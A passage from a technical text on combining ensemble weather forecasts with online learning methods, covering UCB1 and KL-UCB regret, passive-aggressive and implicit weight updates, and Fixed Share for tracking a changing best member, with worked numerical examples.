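| 2 | 0.3 | 570 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 7,100 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 33,300 | 91 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 81,500 | 223 |

A smaller gap raises the bound because the forecaster needs more picks to detect it, even though each wrong pick adds less regret. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, points out that with two members the regret cannot exceed ΔT, so the hardest gap for a given T is an intermediate one. For UCB1's bound and 1,000 rounds, the hardest gap is about 0.24, where the bound and ΔT are both about 236.

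Exp3's regret bound for two members and 1,000 rounds is 53, and it holds even if the members' averages change over time. With a gap of 0.1 between those averages, UCB1's bound becomes lower than Exp3's only after about 380,000 rounds. That is more than a thousand years of daily forecasts, so logarithmic growth is a poor reason to choose UCB1 for a daily forecast.

### How UCB1 does in practice

The actual regret is much lower than the bound. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, show how to calculate it approximately. Picking a member usually raises its optimistic loss, so the forecaster soon turns to another, and the members' optimistic losses stay nearly level. If A is better than B by Δ and their averages are close to their expected values, this means that

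$$\Delta\approx\sqrt{2\ln T}\,\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_B}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_A}}\Big),\qquad n_A+n_B=T.$$

With a gap of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the solution is about 751 picks of A and 249 of B, so the regret is about 25.

| Rounds | Always picking B | UCB1's bound | UCB1's approximate regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 369 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 553 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 737 | 88 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 921 | 173 |

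Han and colleagues prove the approximation for normally distributed rewards. In their simulations with two members and 3,000 rounds, the approximation closely matched the average regret for gaps from 0.01 to 0.25.

The bound is too high mainly because the proof allows for an average that is off by a full bonus, so it assumes UCB1 may keep picking B until the bonus shrinks to half the gap. Averages are usually much more accurate than that, so UCB1 mostly stops picking B once the bonus shrinks to the size of the gap. That takes a quarter as many picks, and in very long runs the bound settles at about four times the actual regret.

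Even so, 25 is not impressive. Picking at random costs 50, so 1,000 rounds of learning have only halved the regret.

### Smaller bonuses and KL-UCB

A smaller bonus means fewer picks of poor members. Seldin notes that removing an unnecessary step from the original proof allows a bonus of $\sqrt{3\ln t/(2n)}$. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) shows that a bonus of about half the original size reduces the 8 in the bound to 1/2, the lowest possible constant for a bound of this form.

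Their main proposal, KL-UCB, also takes the level of the average into account. It replaces a member's optimistic loss with the smallest q that satisfies

$$n\,d(\bar\ell,q)\le\ln t,\qquad d(p,q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The function d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that gives the method its name, measures how implausible an average of p would be if the expected loss were q. The formula comes from losses that are always 0 or 1, but it is safe for any losses between 0 and 1, because no others spread more widely around a given mean. (The proof adds 3 ln ln t to the right-hand side, which Garivier and Cappé recommend leaving out in practice.)

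| Method | Leading term of the bound | Two members, gap 0.1, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1, bonus $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ | 8 ln T/Δ | 553 |
| Bonus $\sqrt{3\ln t/(2n)}$ | 6 ln T/Δ | 415 |
| Bonus $\sqrt{\ln t/n}$ | 4 ln T/Δ | 278 |
| Bonus $\sqrt{(\ln t+3\ln\ln t)/(2n)}$ | ln T/(2Δ) | 35, leading term only |
| KL-UCB, expected losses 0.1 and 0.2 | Δ ln T/d(0.2, 0.1) | 16, leading term only |

The last two figures omit some terms in the proven bounds. These terms grow like ln ln T and are not negligible at 1,000 rounds.

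KL-UCB helps most when average losses are close to 0, as they often are after division by the largest possible error. In the French temperature example, dividing squared errors by 100 gives the best member an average loss of about 0.02. If that member has been picked 500 times in 1,000 rounds, UCB1 subtracts 0.166 from its average, or nearly 17 squared degrees. KL-UCB subtracts only about 0.015, or 1.5 squared degrees. A difference of one squared degree between two members would be large in practice, yet UCB1 would still pick the worse one about 470 times in the first 1,000 rounds.

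Garivier and Cappé compared the methods over 50,000 simulated runs of two members with 0-or-1 rewards averaging 0.9 and 0.8. By round 20,000, most methods had picked the worse member only about 300 times on average, for a regret of about 30. UCB1's regret bound at that round is 793. The basic UCB in this test used half of UCB1's bonus. KL-UCB was the only method that did better than this basic UCB in all their experiments.

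Both did poorly in a test with five members whose rewards were mostly small and occasionally large, up to a cap of 10. Forecast errors often have this shape. UCB-Tuned, a variant that Auer and colleagues proposed without a regret bound, did far better. It uses the bonus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}\,\min\Big\{\frac14,\;V\Big\}},$$

where V is the sample variance of the member's rewards plus $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$. A member with steady losses thus gets a smaller bonus. A version of KL-UCB designed for this kind of reward did as well.

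*Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) describes another option, empirical KL-UCB, for general bounded rewards. It is suitable for runs of up to about 10,000 rounds, or 27 years of daily forecasts, but its regret bound for such rewards was still a conjecture.

If bonuses are small, the forecaster may drop the best member after a few bad early results and take a very long time to return to it. Garivier and Cappé found that such runs are rare but have such high regret that 1,000 simulations were too few to measure the average regret reliably. They consider UCB-Tuned "a very risky algorithm" for this reason.

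### Do forecast errors meet the assumption?

UCB1's bound assumes that each member's rewards are independent draws from one distribution. Auer and colleagues note that it is enough for the expected value of each member's next reward, given its past rewards, to stay the same. Different members' rewards may depend on one another, so the bound still holds if one storm worsens every member's forecast on the same day.

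The condition applies to the losses, not to the quantity that the members forecast. Temperatures follow the seasons, but *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction* points out that the losses can still be independent, for example if each member predicts the outcome perfectly apart from independent noise. Real forecast errors are rarely independent.

Autocorrelation, the tendency of errors to come in runs, violates even the weaker condition. Suppose the correlation between a member's losses is 0.5 from one pick to the next and halves with each further pick. The variance of a long average is three times what independent losses would give, so an average of 300 losses is about as precise as an average of 100 independent ones. The bonus would have to be about 1.7 times as large to give the same protection.

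In practice the original bonus may still be large enough. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a standard deviation of up to 0.5, the largest possible for losses between 0 and 1. If the actual standard deviation is 0.15, the variance is about an eleventh of the maximum, which more than offsets the threefold increase. Autocorrelation alone may therefore do little harm, but the theorem no longer guarantees the result.

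Seasons also violate the condition. Suppose A always loses 0.1 less than B, and both lose 0.3 more in winter. The members' averages then depend partly on when the forecaster picked them. By the level-loss calculation, UCB1 would pick B about 123 times over 180 summer rounds and 180 winter rounds, compared with 115 if losses didn't rise in winter. A season that makes B better than A does more harm, because the averages then mix two different rankings.

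Carefully designed losses can make UCB1's regret grow almost in proportion to T, as examples in Zimmert's *Adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2020) show. UCB1 is deterministic, so its picks are predictable. Seldin nevertheless calls it "actually pretty robust" against sequences that don't exploit knowledge of the algorithm. For weather forecasts, the main worry is ordinary changes in the members' ranking.

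### With full information, only the averages matter

When the forecaster scores every member in every round, all the members have the same n and therefore the same bonus. Subtracting it from every average doesn't change which is lowest, so UCB1 picks the member with the lowest average loss, which is also the one with the lowest total loss. This rule is follow-the-leader, which fails badly when the lead keeps changing.

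Under bandit feedback, the bonus prevents a different failure, in which the forecaster permanently abandons the better member after an unlucky trial. Suppose A loses 1 with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.3, and both otherwise lose 0. Without the bonus, the forecaster tries each once and then always picks the lower average. In 14% of runs, A loses 1 on its only trial and B loses 0. B's average can never reach 1 after that, so the forecaster never returns to A, and the regret grows in proportion to T. *Bandits with Side Observations* (Degenne, Garcelon and Perchet, 2018) contains the same observation about follow-the-leader under bandit feedback.

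With full information and independent losses, the forecaster goes on scoring A whatever it picks. For two members, the probability that the wrong one leads after s rounds is at most $e^{-s\Delta^2/2}$. Adding this up over all rounds gives a pseudo-regret of at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{1-e^{-\Delta^2/2}},$$

or about 20 for a gap of 0.1, however long the run. A forecaster who has every member's errors therefore gains nothing from UCB1's bonus, and should not quote UCB1's bound.

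Regret depends on which losses the forecaster sees as well as how many. In an exercise in Seldin's book, the forecaster sees one loss per round but can choose which member it comes from, including one it didn't use. The regret then stops growing, because the forecaster can test a poor member without issuing its forecast.

Occasional extra scores are enough to keep the regret bounded. Degenne and colleagues study a forecaster who sees the loss of its own pick and, in a fraction ε of rounds, the loss of one other member without having to pick it. For two members, their algorithm keeps the regret below a constant of order ln(1/ε)/Δ, apart from smaller factors. An agency that can run a second model once a week could use those runs as the extra scores, as long as the averages are stable.

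### After the best member changes

UCB1 gives a loss from the first round as much weight as one from yesterday. Suppose B loses 0.4 in every round, while A loses 0.3 at first and 0.5 after a change. A should lose its place immediately, but its average still includes all the good rounds. The same calculation with level optimistic losses gives these approximate delays:

| Change after round | Picks of A and B before the change | Rounds until UCB1 picks B more often than A | Picks of A in those rounds |
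|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 751 and 249 | 235 | 124 |
| 10,000 | 9,123 and 877 | 6,100 | 3,900 |

After the later change, UCB1 favours the wrong member for another 6,100 rounds, which is nearly 17 years of daily forecasts or about four months of half-hourly ones. Its total loss over those rounds is about 390 higher than that of a forecaster who switched at once. The delay grows faster than the length of the record because A's average includes more old losses and UCB1 tries B less often.

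Follow-the-leader with full information is even slower here, taking another 1,000 or 10,000 rounds to switch. UCB1 returns to B sooner because each pick of A reduces A's bonus.

UCB1 reacts much faster when a neglected member improves. Suppose A loses 0.4 throughout, and B loses 0.5 for 10,000 rounds and 0.3 afterwards. When B improves, UCB1 is still picking it about once every 30 rounds. The first pick after the improvement lowers B's average by more than it reduces B's bonus, so B has a better score in the next round and the forecaster keeps picking it. B's average responds quickly because it contains fewer than 900 old losses, while the average of a long-standing favourite contains more than 9,000. Discounted UCB reduces this inertia by giving old losses less weight, and sliding-window UCB does so by dropping them.

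## Adjusting the weights by passive-aggressive updates

Passive-aggressive (PA) updates keep only the current weights, whereas UCB1 and exponential weights keep averages or totals over the whole past. After each outcome, the forecaster checks whether the combined forecast was within a tolerance ε of the outcome. If it was, the forecaster leaves the weights unchanged; otherwise, the forecaster makes the smallest change to the weights that would have brought the forecast within ε.

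Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006) developed the method for classification in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms* and extended it to numerical predictions. The inputs can be any list of numbers, and in an ensemble they are the members' forecasts. The method needs full information, and its guarantees compare the forecaster with any fixed set of weights, including one that puts all the weight on a single member.

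### The smallest sufficient step

Let $x_t$ be the vector of the K members' forecasts in round t and $w_t$ the vector of weights, so that the combined forecast is $\hat y_t=w_t\cdot x_t=\sum_i w_{i,t}x_{i,t}$. The forecaster's ε-insensitive loss is

$$\hat\ell_t=\max\{0,\;|y_t-\hat y_t|-\varepsilon\}.$$

The new weights are the nearest ones to $w_t$ that would have had no loss:

$$w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\;\tfrac12\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad |w\cdot x_t-y_t|\le\varepsilon,$$

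where ‖v‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Changing the weights by v changes the forecast by $v\cdot x_t$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most ‖v‖ times ‖x_t‖ in size, with equality only if v points along $x_t$ or directly against it. The forecast has to move by $\hat\ell_t$, so the shortest sufficient change runs along $x_t$:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\operatorname{sign}(y_t-\hat y_t)\,\tau_t\,x_t,\qquad \tau_t=\frac{\hat\ell_t}{\lVert x_t\rVert^2}.$$

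Suppose two members forecast 1.0 and 0.4, both weights are 0.5, ε is 0.02 and the outcome is 0.6. The combined forecast is 0.7, so the error is 0.1 and the loss is 0.08. The squared length of the forecast vector is 1 + 0.16 = 1.16, so τ is 0.08 / 1.16, or about 0.069. The forecast was too high, so the first weight falls by 0.069 × 1.0 and the second by 0.069 × 0.4. The new weights are about 0.431 and 0.472. They would have given a forecast of 0.62, which differs from the outcome by exactly ε.

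The second member loses weight even though its forecast was too low. The first member loses more weight because its forecast was the larger number, not because its error was larger. The new weights sum to 0.903 instead of 1, so if both members forecast 1.0 next time, the ensemble will forecast 0.90.

### Two softer versions, PA-I and PA-II

The basic step fits the latest outcome, however unusual it was. Crammer and colleagues therefore give two versions that may leave part of the error uncorrected, with a penalty set by a parameter C. The best change still lies along $x_t$, so only its size τ remains to be chosen. A step of size τ moves the weights a distance of τ‖x_t‖ and leaves a loss of $\hat\ell_t-\tau\lVert x_t\rVert^2$.

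PA-I charges C times the remaining loss, so it minimises

$$\tfrac12\tau^2\lVert x_t\rVert^2+C\,(\hat\ell_t-\tau\lVert x_t\rVert^2).$$

The derivative is $(\tau-C)\lVert x_t\rVert^2$, so a larger step pays until τ reaches C or the loss reaches zero. PA-II charges C times the square of the remaining loss, and setting the derivative to zero gives $\tau=2C(\hat\ell_t-\tau\lVert x_t\rVert^2)$. The two steps are therefore

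$$\tau_t=\min\Big\{C,\;\frac{\hat\ell_t}{\lVert x_t\rVert^2}\Big\}\;\;\text{(PA-I)},\qquad \tau_t=\frac{\hat\ell_t}{\lVert x_t\rVert^2+\frac{1}{2C}}\;\;\text{(PA-II)}.$$

The difference matters most when an outcome is recorded incorrectly. The last column below shows the effect of recording 0.6 as 6.0.

| Version | New weights, outcome 0.6 | New weights, outcome recorded as 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| PA | 0.43 and 0.47 | 5.05 and 2.32 |
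| PA-I, C = 0.05 | 0.45 and 0.48 | 0.55 and 0.52 |
| PA-II, C = 0.5 | 0.46 and 0.49 | 2.94 and 1.48 |

PA-I caps each step at C, which limits the damage from any one outcome. PA-II shrinks small and large corrections in the same proportion, so a large recording error can still distort the weights badly. PA-I is therefore safer for data with occasional gross errors.

Crammer and colleagues recommend a small C for noisy data. In a simulated classification task with 10,000 examples, 2% of them mislabelled, a C of 100 reduced the error rate quickly, but the final error rate was higher than with a C of 0.001. A value of C chosen for one version or unit of measurement can't be reused for another. If a change of units makes forecasts and outcomes 1,000 times larger, keeping the same weights requires dividing C by 1,000 for PA-I and by a million for PA-II.

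### What unrestricted weights gain and risk

Weights that needn't sum to 1 can remove a bias that all the members share. If every member forecasts 10% too much electricity demand, no convex combination can correct the error, but weights that sum to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, correct it completely. If every member is instead always 2 °C too warm, scaling the forecasts down corrects them at only one temperature. The forecaster can remove this constant bias by adding an artificial member that always forecasts 1, whose weight can settle at −2.

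Negative weights can also cancel errors that members have in common. Suppose member B's error each day is twice member A's, in the same direction. Doubling A's forecast and subtracting B's then gives the exact outcome. But if the two errors become independent, with the same standard deviations as before, the combination's error has a standard deviation 2.8 times A's, compared with 1.1 times A's for the plain average. The combined forecast can also fall outside the members' range, even when the members all agree and are right.

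### The loss bounds

Crammer and colleagues compare the forecaster with any fixed weights u, called the comparator, whose ε-insensitive loss in round t is $\ell_t(u)$. The proof follows the squared distance between $w_t$ and u. If the forecast was too high by more than ε, the update subtracts $\tau_tx_t$, and

$$\lVert w_t-u\rVert^2-\lVert w_{t+1}-u\rVert^2=2\tau_t(\hat y_t-u\cdot x_t)-\tau_t^2\lVert x_t\rVert^2.$$

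The forecast $\hat y_t$ is above the outcome by $\hat\ell_t+\varepsilon$, and the comparator's forecast is above it by at most $\ell_t(u)+\varepsilon$. The same argument works with the signs reversed. Over all the rounds, the left-hand side adds up to at most the squared distance from the starting weights to u. Crammer and colleagues start with every weight at zero, which gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\tau_t\big(2\hat\ell_t-\tau_t\lVert x_t\rVert^2-2\ell_t(u)\big)\;\le\;\lVert u\rVert^2.$$

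All their bounds come from substituting each step size into this inequality. For PA-II, the only other step is to bound $2\tau_t\ell_t(u)$ by $\tau_t^2/(2C)+2C\,\ell_t(u)^2$. In the table, R is an upper bound on ‖x_t‖, and $L=\sum_t\ell_t(u)^2$ is the comparator's total squared loss.

| Version | Condition | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| PA | The comparator never misses by more than ε | $\sum\hat\ell_t^2\le R^2\lVert u\rVert^2$ |
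| PA | Every forecast vector has length 1 | $\sum\hat\ell_t^2\le(\lVert u\rVert+2\sqrt L)^2$ |
| PA-I | None | $\sum\tau_t\hat\ell_t\le\lVert u\rVert^2+2C\sum\ell_t(u)$ |
| PA-II | None beyond the limit R | $\sum\hat\ell_t^2\le\big(R^2+\frac1{2C}\big)\big(\lVert u\rVert^2+2CL\big)$ |

The PA-I theorem bounds the number of classification mistakes, a quantity that has no direct meaning for a temperature forecast. The inequality shown here is a step in its proof that also holds for numerical outcomes.

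### Are they regret bounds?

The first row of the table is a regret bound because the comparator's loss there is zero, but few ensembles have a set of weights whose forecasts are never wrong by more than ε. Under the bound in the second row, the forecaster's loss can be about four times the comparator's, so the regret can grow in proportion to T.

This can happen. Suppose the ensemble has one member, which always forecasts 1, the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, and ε is zero. Basic PA starts with a weight of 0 and always forecasts the previous outcome after that, so its squared error is 1 in every round. The comparator, a fixed weight of 0.5, has a squared error of 0.25 in every round. After 1,000 rounds, PA's total loss is 1,000 and the comparator's is 250, which is the full factor of four. The member's total loss is 500, so PA's regret against the ensemble's only member is 500.

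For PA-II, multiplying out the bound and subtracting L gives

$$\sum_t\hat\ell_t^2-L\;\le\;2CR^2L+\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{2C}+R^2\lVert u\rVert^2.$$

With a fixed C, the first term is a fixed multiple of the comparator's loss. If R and C are both 1 and the comparator loses 0.01 per round, the bound allows the forecaster to lose 0.03 per round forever. This isn't a useful regret bound, because L normally grows in proportion to T.

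Choosing C to suit L solves the problem. The first term rises with C and the second falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $C=\lVert u\rVert/(2R\sqrt L)$. Each is then $R\lVert u\rVert\sqrt L$, so

$$\sum_t\hat\ell_t^2-L\;\le\;2R\lVert u\rVert\sqrt L+R^2\lVert u\rVert^2.$$

This is a true regret bound, of order √T when L grows like T. In the example with alternating outcomes, it limits the excess to about 16, compared with 750 for basic PA. The forecaster must know either L or an upper limit on L in advance. If the upper limit is used, it replaces L in both the formula for C and the bound.

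A single member is the comparator with a weight of 1 on that member and 0 on the others, so its norm ‖u‖ is 1. Every convex combination, including the best fixed one, has a norm of at most 1. For ten members with forecasts between 0 and 1, R is at most √10. If the best member has a mean squared error of 0.01 over 1,000 rounds, L is 10 and the bound is 30 with ε at zero. Exponential weights has a bound of 4.6 against the best member and, with the gradient trick, 68 against the best fixed combination. PA-II's bound of 30 can therefore be the better guarantee against combinations, provided the forecaster guesses L well. If the only known limit on L is 1,000, the bound rises to 210.

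These bounds apply to the squared ε-insensitive loss. When ε is above zero, a forecaster who misses by exactly ε every round has zero loss, as does a comparator that is always right. The regret in ordinary squared error can then be as much as ε² per round without violating the bounds.

Kulis and Bartlett (2010), in *Implicit Online Learning*, show how to avoid guessing L. They analyse a step for squared error that is identical to PA-II with ε set to zero and a learning rate of 2C. If the learning rate falls like 1/√t, the regret is of order √T, as long as the slopes of the loss and the distance between the weights and the comparator stay bounded.

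### Why the zero point matters

R depends on the size of the forecasts, not on how much the members disagree. For eleven temperature forecasts near 290 kelvin, R is about 290√11, or 962. If the best member has a mean squared error of 1.9 squared degrees over 1,250 days, as in the French temperature data, the PA-II bound allows a mean squared error about 815 squared degrees higher, even with the best possible C. This bound is so loose that a forecaster who missed by 28 degrees every day would satisfy it.

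The problem also affects the weights. Suppose two equally weighted members forecast 292 and 288 kelvin, the outcome is 289 and ε is zero. Basic PA reduces both weights by about 0.0017, because the two forecasts are nearly the same number. The correction scales the whole forecast down by a third of a percent and gives the forecaster almost no information about which member is better.

Subtracting the members' unweighted average from every forecast and from the outcome fixes this. The forecasts become 2 and −2, the outcome becomes −1, and the combined forecast becomes 0. The step size is 1/8, and the weights move to 0.25 and 0.75. With these weights, the combined forecast is 289 after adding the average back. If the French members stay within 3 °C of their daily average, R falls to about 10 and the bound falls to about 0.85 squared degrees per day.

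After this change, the effective weights on the original forecasts always sum to 1, because any weight missing from the sum goes to the plain average. Single members and convex combinations already meet this condition, so they remain available as comparators, but the ensemble can no longer correct a shared bias by scaling. A forecaster can still correct a constant bias by adding the artificial member that always forecasts 1. Subtracting a fixed typical temperature instead keeps the ability to scale, but leaves a larger R.

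### PA-I as a proximal step

The objective that PA-I minimises can be written as

$$w_{t+1}=\arg\min_w\;\tfrac12\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2+C\,\ell_t(w).$$

Optimisers call this update a proximal step, and online learning researchers call it an implicit update. In *Temporal Variability in Implicit Online Learning* (2020), Campolongo and Orabona traced the idea back to at least 1965 and described the method of Crammer and colleagues as a reinvention of it for particular losses. C acts as the learning rate.

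Ordinary gradient descent uses the slope of the loss at the old weights, so for this loss it takes a step of size C whenever the forecast misses by more than ε. In the first example, with C = 0.5, it would move the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 0.3. The forecast would drop from 0.7 to 0.12, far past the outcome of 0.6, whereas PA-I stops at 0.62. But when C is small enough, the two methods take the same steps. Chen and Orabona (2023), in *Generalized Implicit Follow-The-Regularized-Leader*, likewise say that methods using the full loss have a big advantage in practice but may be no better in the worst case.

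The proximal form also gives PA-I a regret bound for the ε-insensitive loss itself, without a factor on the comparator's loss. Because $w_{t+1}$ minimises the expression above and the loss is convex,

$$\ell_t(w_{t+1})-\ell_t(u)\le\frac{\lVert w_t-u\rVert^2-\lVert w_{t+1}-u\rVert^2-\lVert w_{t+1}-w_t\rVert^2}{2C}.$$

The forecaster's actual loss is $\ell_t(w_t)$. If the update moves the weights by a distance s, this is at most Rs higher than $\ell_t(w_{t+1})$, and $Rs-s^2/(2C)$ is never more than CR²/2. Adding over the rounds gives

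$$\sum_t\hat\ell_t-\sum_t\ell_t(u)\;\le\;\frac{\lVert w_1-u\rVert^2}{2C}+\frac{CR^2T}{2},$$

which is smallest at $C=\lVert w_1-u\rVert/(R\sqrt T)$, where it equals $R\lVert w_1-u\rVert\sqrt T$.

For ten members with forecasts between 0 and 1 and 1,000 rounds, starting from the plain average, PA-I's bound against the best member is 95, compared with 34 for exponential weights. If the members always stay within 0.1 of their average and the forecaster subtracts that average, PA-I's bound falls to 9.5. The same agreement lowers the bound for exponential weights to 6.8, because the members' losses then differ by at most 0.2 in any round.

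### When the loss changes slowly

Campolongo and Orabona also prove a bound that depends on how much the loss function changes from one round to the next. They define its temporal variability as

$$V_T=\sum_{t=2}^T\max_{w\in\mathcal V}\big(\ell_t(w)-\ell_{t-1}(w)\big),$$

where 𝒱 is the set of weights the forecaster may use. With a constant C, the regret is at most $\lVert w_1-u\rVert^2/(2C)+\ell_1(w_1)+V_T$. If the loss function never changes, the regret stays below a constant.

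For unrestricted weights, $V_T$ is usually infinite, so this bound needs a limited set such as the convex combinations. The forecaster must then minimise within that set, and the simple PA-I formula no longer suffices. For convex combinations, the change from one round to the next is at most the largest change in any member's error. A cold front that moves the temperature by 10 °C therefore adds nothing to $V_T$ if each member's error stays the same. Steady biases keep $V_T$ small, while errors that fluctuate from day to day make it grow in proportion to T.

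Their algorithm AdaImplicit needs neither T nor $V_T$ in advance. It lowers the learning rate according to how much each update reduces the latest loss, after subtracting the cost of moving the weights. For convex combinations its regret is at most

$$2\min\Big\{\ell_1(w_1)+V_T,\;\sqrt{3\textstyle\sum_t\lVert x_t\rVert^2}\Big\}.$$

With ten members, forecasts between 0 and 1, and 1,000 rounds, the second part comes to 346, so the first part is better only if the members' errors change by less than about 0.17 per round.

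### What happens under drift

In an earlier example with 100 rounds, one of two members lost 0 and the other 1 in every round, and they swapped places after round 50. Exponential weights with η = 1 lost about 50.5. Suppose the losses are absolute errors, the poor member is always too high and the forecaster subtracts the members' average forecast. Starting from equal weights, basic PA with ε = 0 loses 0.5 in the first round and 1 in round 51, or 1.5 in total. It corrects the weights in one step each time because it doesn't accumulate past losses. PA-I with C = 0.1 takes 20 rounds to adjust to the switch and loses 13.25 in total.

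That example has no noise, which is ideal for basic PA. After each update, basic PA's weights would have had no loss in the round just finished, so its next loss comes entirely from the change between rounds. *A Closer Look at Temporal Variability in Dynamic Online Learning* (Campolongo and Orabona, 2021) analyses a "greedy" strategy with this property, which always uses weights that minimise the latest loss. Its regret is at most about $V_T$, even against a comparator that changes in every round. But if the better member changes in every round, the greedy strategy fails in the same way as follow-the-leader.

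An implicit update with a suitable learning rate combines this protection with a guarantee for noisy data. Campolongo and Orabona measure drift by the path length P, the total distance the comparator's weights move over the run. If the forecaster knows an upper limit on P, the regret against the moving comparator is of order $\min\{V_T,\sqrt{T(1+P)}\}$. When the comparator switches from one member to another, it moves a distance of √2. For convex combinations and at most S switches, their theorem gives a tracking regret of at most

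$$2\min\Big\{\ell_1(w_1)+V_T,\;\sqrt{(3+2S)\textstyle\sum_t\lVert x_t\rVert^2}\Big\}.$$

The table gives the second part for ten members and 1,000 rounds.

| Switches (S) | Forecasts between 0 and 1 | Forecasts within 0.1 of the average, average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 35 |
| 3 | 600 | 60 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 100 |

With 11 switches, the bound in the middle column reaches the largest possible regret, so it is vacuous. In the last column, no convex combination can trail the best member by more than 0.2 per round, or 200 in total, so a bound of 100 still rules out regret between 100 and 200.

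The $V_T$ part is best suited to errors that stay constant apart from a few jumps, such as biases that change only when an agency upgrades a model. If the losses change in only S rounds, Campolongo and Orabona's bound is of order S, compared with √(TS) for Fixed Share. Random noise removes this advantage, because $V_T$ counts it as change. Their proof that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate than $V_T$ uses outcomes that jump at random between two values. These outcomes don't drift, but no algorithm can keep up with a comparator that may follow every jump.

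In *Online Saddle Point Problem and Online Convex-Concave Optimization*, Meng and Liu (2023) describe an extension by Scroccaro and colleagues that compares each loss function with a prediction of it instead of with the previous loss function. For half-hourly forecasts whose errors follow a daily cycle, the prediction could be the loss function from the same half-hour on the previous day.

If the forecaster has no limit on P, Campolongo and Orabona use a version of ML-Prod to shift weight between the greedy strategy and an algorithm designed to do well over every stretch of rounds. The regret keeps the same order up to logarithmic factors, but the method requires losses with a known range, and its computation per round grows with ln T.

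## Following a best member that changes

If each of the six days in the running example is repeated 100 times in a row, A is the best member for the first 300 days and B for the next 300. B has the lowest total loss of any single member, 230, but following A and then B gives a total loss of only 90. Exponential weights guarantees a regret of at most 18 against the best single member over these 600 rounds, so its total loss can reach 248 without violating the guarantee.

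With exponential weights, the member with the lowest total loss always has the largest weight, whatever the learning rate. By day 300, A's total loss is so far below the others' that A keeps the largest weight until day 480. C then has the largest weight until around day 550, when B, the best member since day 301, finally overtakes it.

### Restarts, windows and discounting

A forecaster who knows when the best member will change can restart exponential weights at each change. With S changes, the regret bounds for the separate stretches add up to at most $\sqrt{(S+1)T\ln K/2}$. For ten members, 1,000 rounds and five changes, this limit is 83, compared with 34 for no changes.

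A forecaster that doesn't know when the best member changes can restart at regular intervals. With 40 blocks of 25 rounds, the regret in a block is at most 5.4 if the best member doesn't change within it. At most five blocks contain a change, and the regret in each of those is at most 25, so the total bound is about 313. Shorter blocks make the forecaster relearn the ranking more often, while longer blocks increase the possible regret from each change. The best block length grows like $(T/S)^{2/3}$, which makes the regret grow like $S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

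A sliding window drops only the oldest round each time, so it avoids suddenly losing everything learned. But it can fail badly when the errors are seasonal. Suppose a year has 360 days, A loses 0 each day in the first half of the year and 1 each day in the second, and B does the reverse. A forecaster who follows the best member of the last 270 days starts each year with a window that contains 180 days of B's good results and only 90 of A's. A takes the lead only after 135 days, and B is equally late in the second half, so the forecaster is wrong three-quarters of the time. Each member is wrong only half of the time, so the regret against even a single member grows by a quarter of a point per day on average.

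Discounting replaces each member's total loss with $\beta L_{i,t-1}+\ell_{i,t}$, where β is slightly below 1. Each loss counts for gradually less as it ages, and the memory is roughly 1/(1 − β) rounds long. With β = 0.99, the forecaster in the seasonal example is wrong for about the first 54 days of each half-year. No discount factor makes it wrong more than half the time in this example, so discounting is safer than a window if the length of the cycle is unknown.

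### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, found a method that needs no blocks or windows and still keeps only one weight per member. Fixed Share adds one step to exponential weights. After the usual update has produced weights $v_{i,t+1}$, the forecaster takes a fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among the members:

$$w_{i,t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,v_{i,t+1}+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

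No weight can fall below α/K, so a member that has done badly for years can recover about as quickly as one that has done badly for months.

The table applies this to the original six days with α = 0.2 and η = 2.5, the values that suit three members, six rounds and one change. The last column shows exponential weights at the same learning rate.

| Weights after day | A | B | C | Next day's loss, Fixed Share | Next day's loss, exponential weights |
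|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.26 | | |

After day 3, the ordinary update gives B a weight of 0.05. Multiplying by 0.8 and adding 0.067 raises it to 0.11, so B starts from a higher weight when A fails on day 4. Compared with exponential weights, Fixed Share loses 0.06 more over the first three days and 0.36 less over the last three, for a total loss of 2.46 instead of 2.76. The plain average loses at most 2.5, so six days are too few for Fixed Share to gain much.

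### The bound for Fixed Share

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, give a proof that also covers several related methods. For a sequence of members with S changes, the argument is close to the one for exponential weights. Fixed Share implicitly gives a weight to every possible sequence. A sequence starts with weight 1/K, and each change multiplies it by α/K. Each round without a change multiplies it by at least 1 − α. These factors replace the 1/K in the earlier proof, and the other half, which uses Hoeffding's lemma, stays the same. The tracking regret is therefore at most

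$$\frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\ln K+S\ln\frac K\alpha+(T-1-S)\ln\frac1{1-\alpha}\Big)+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

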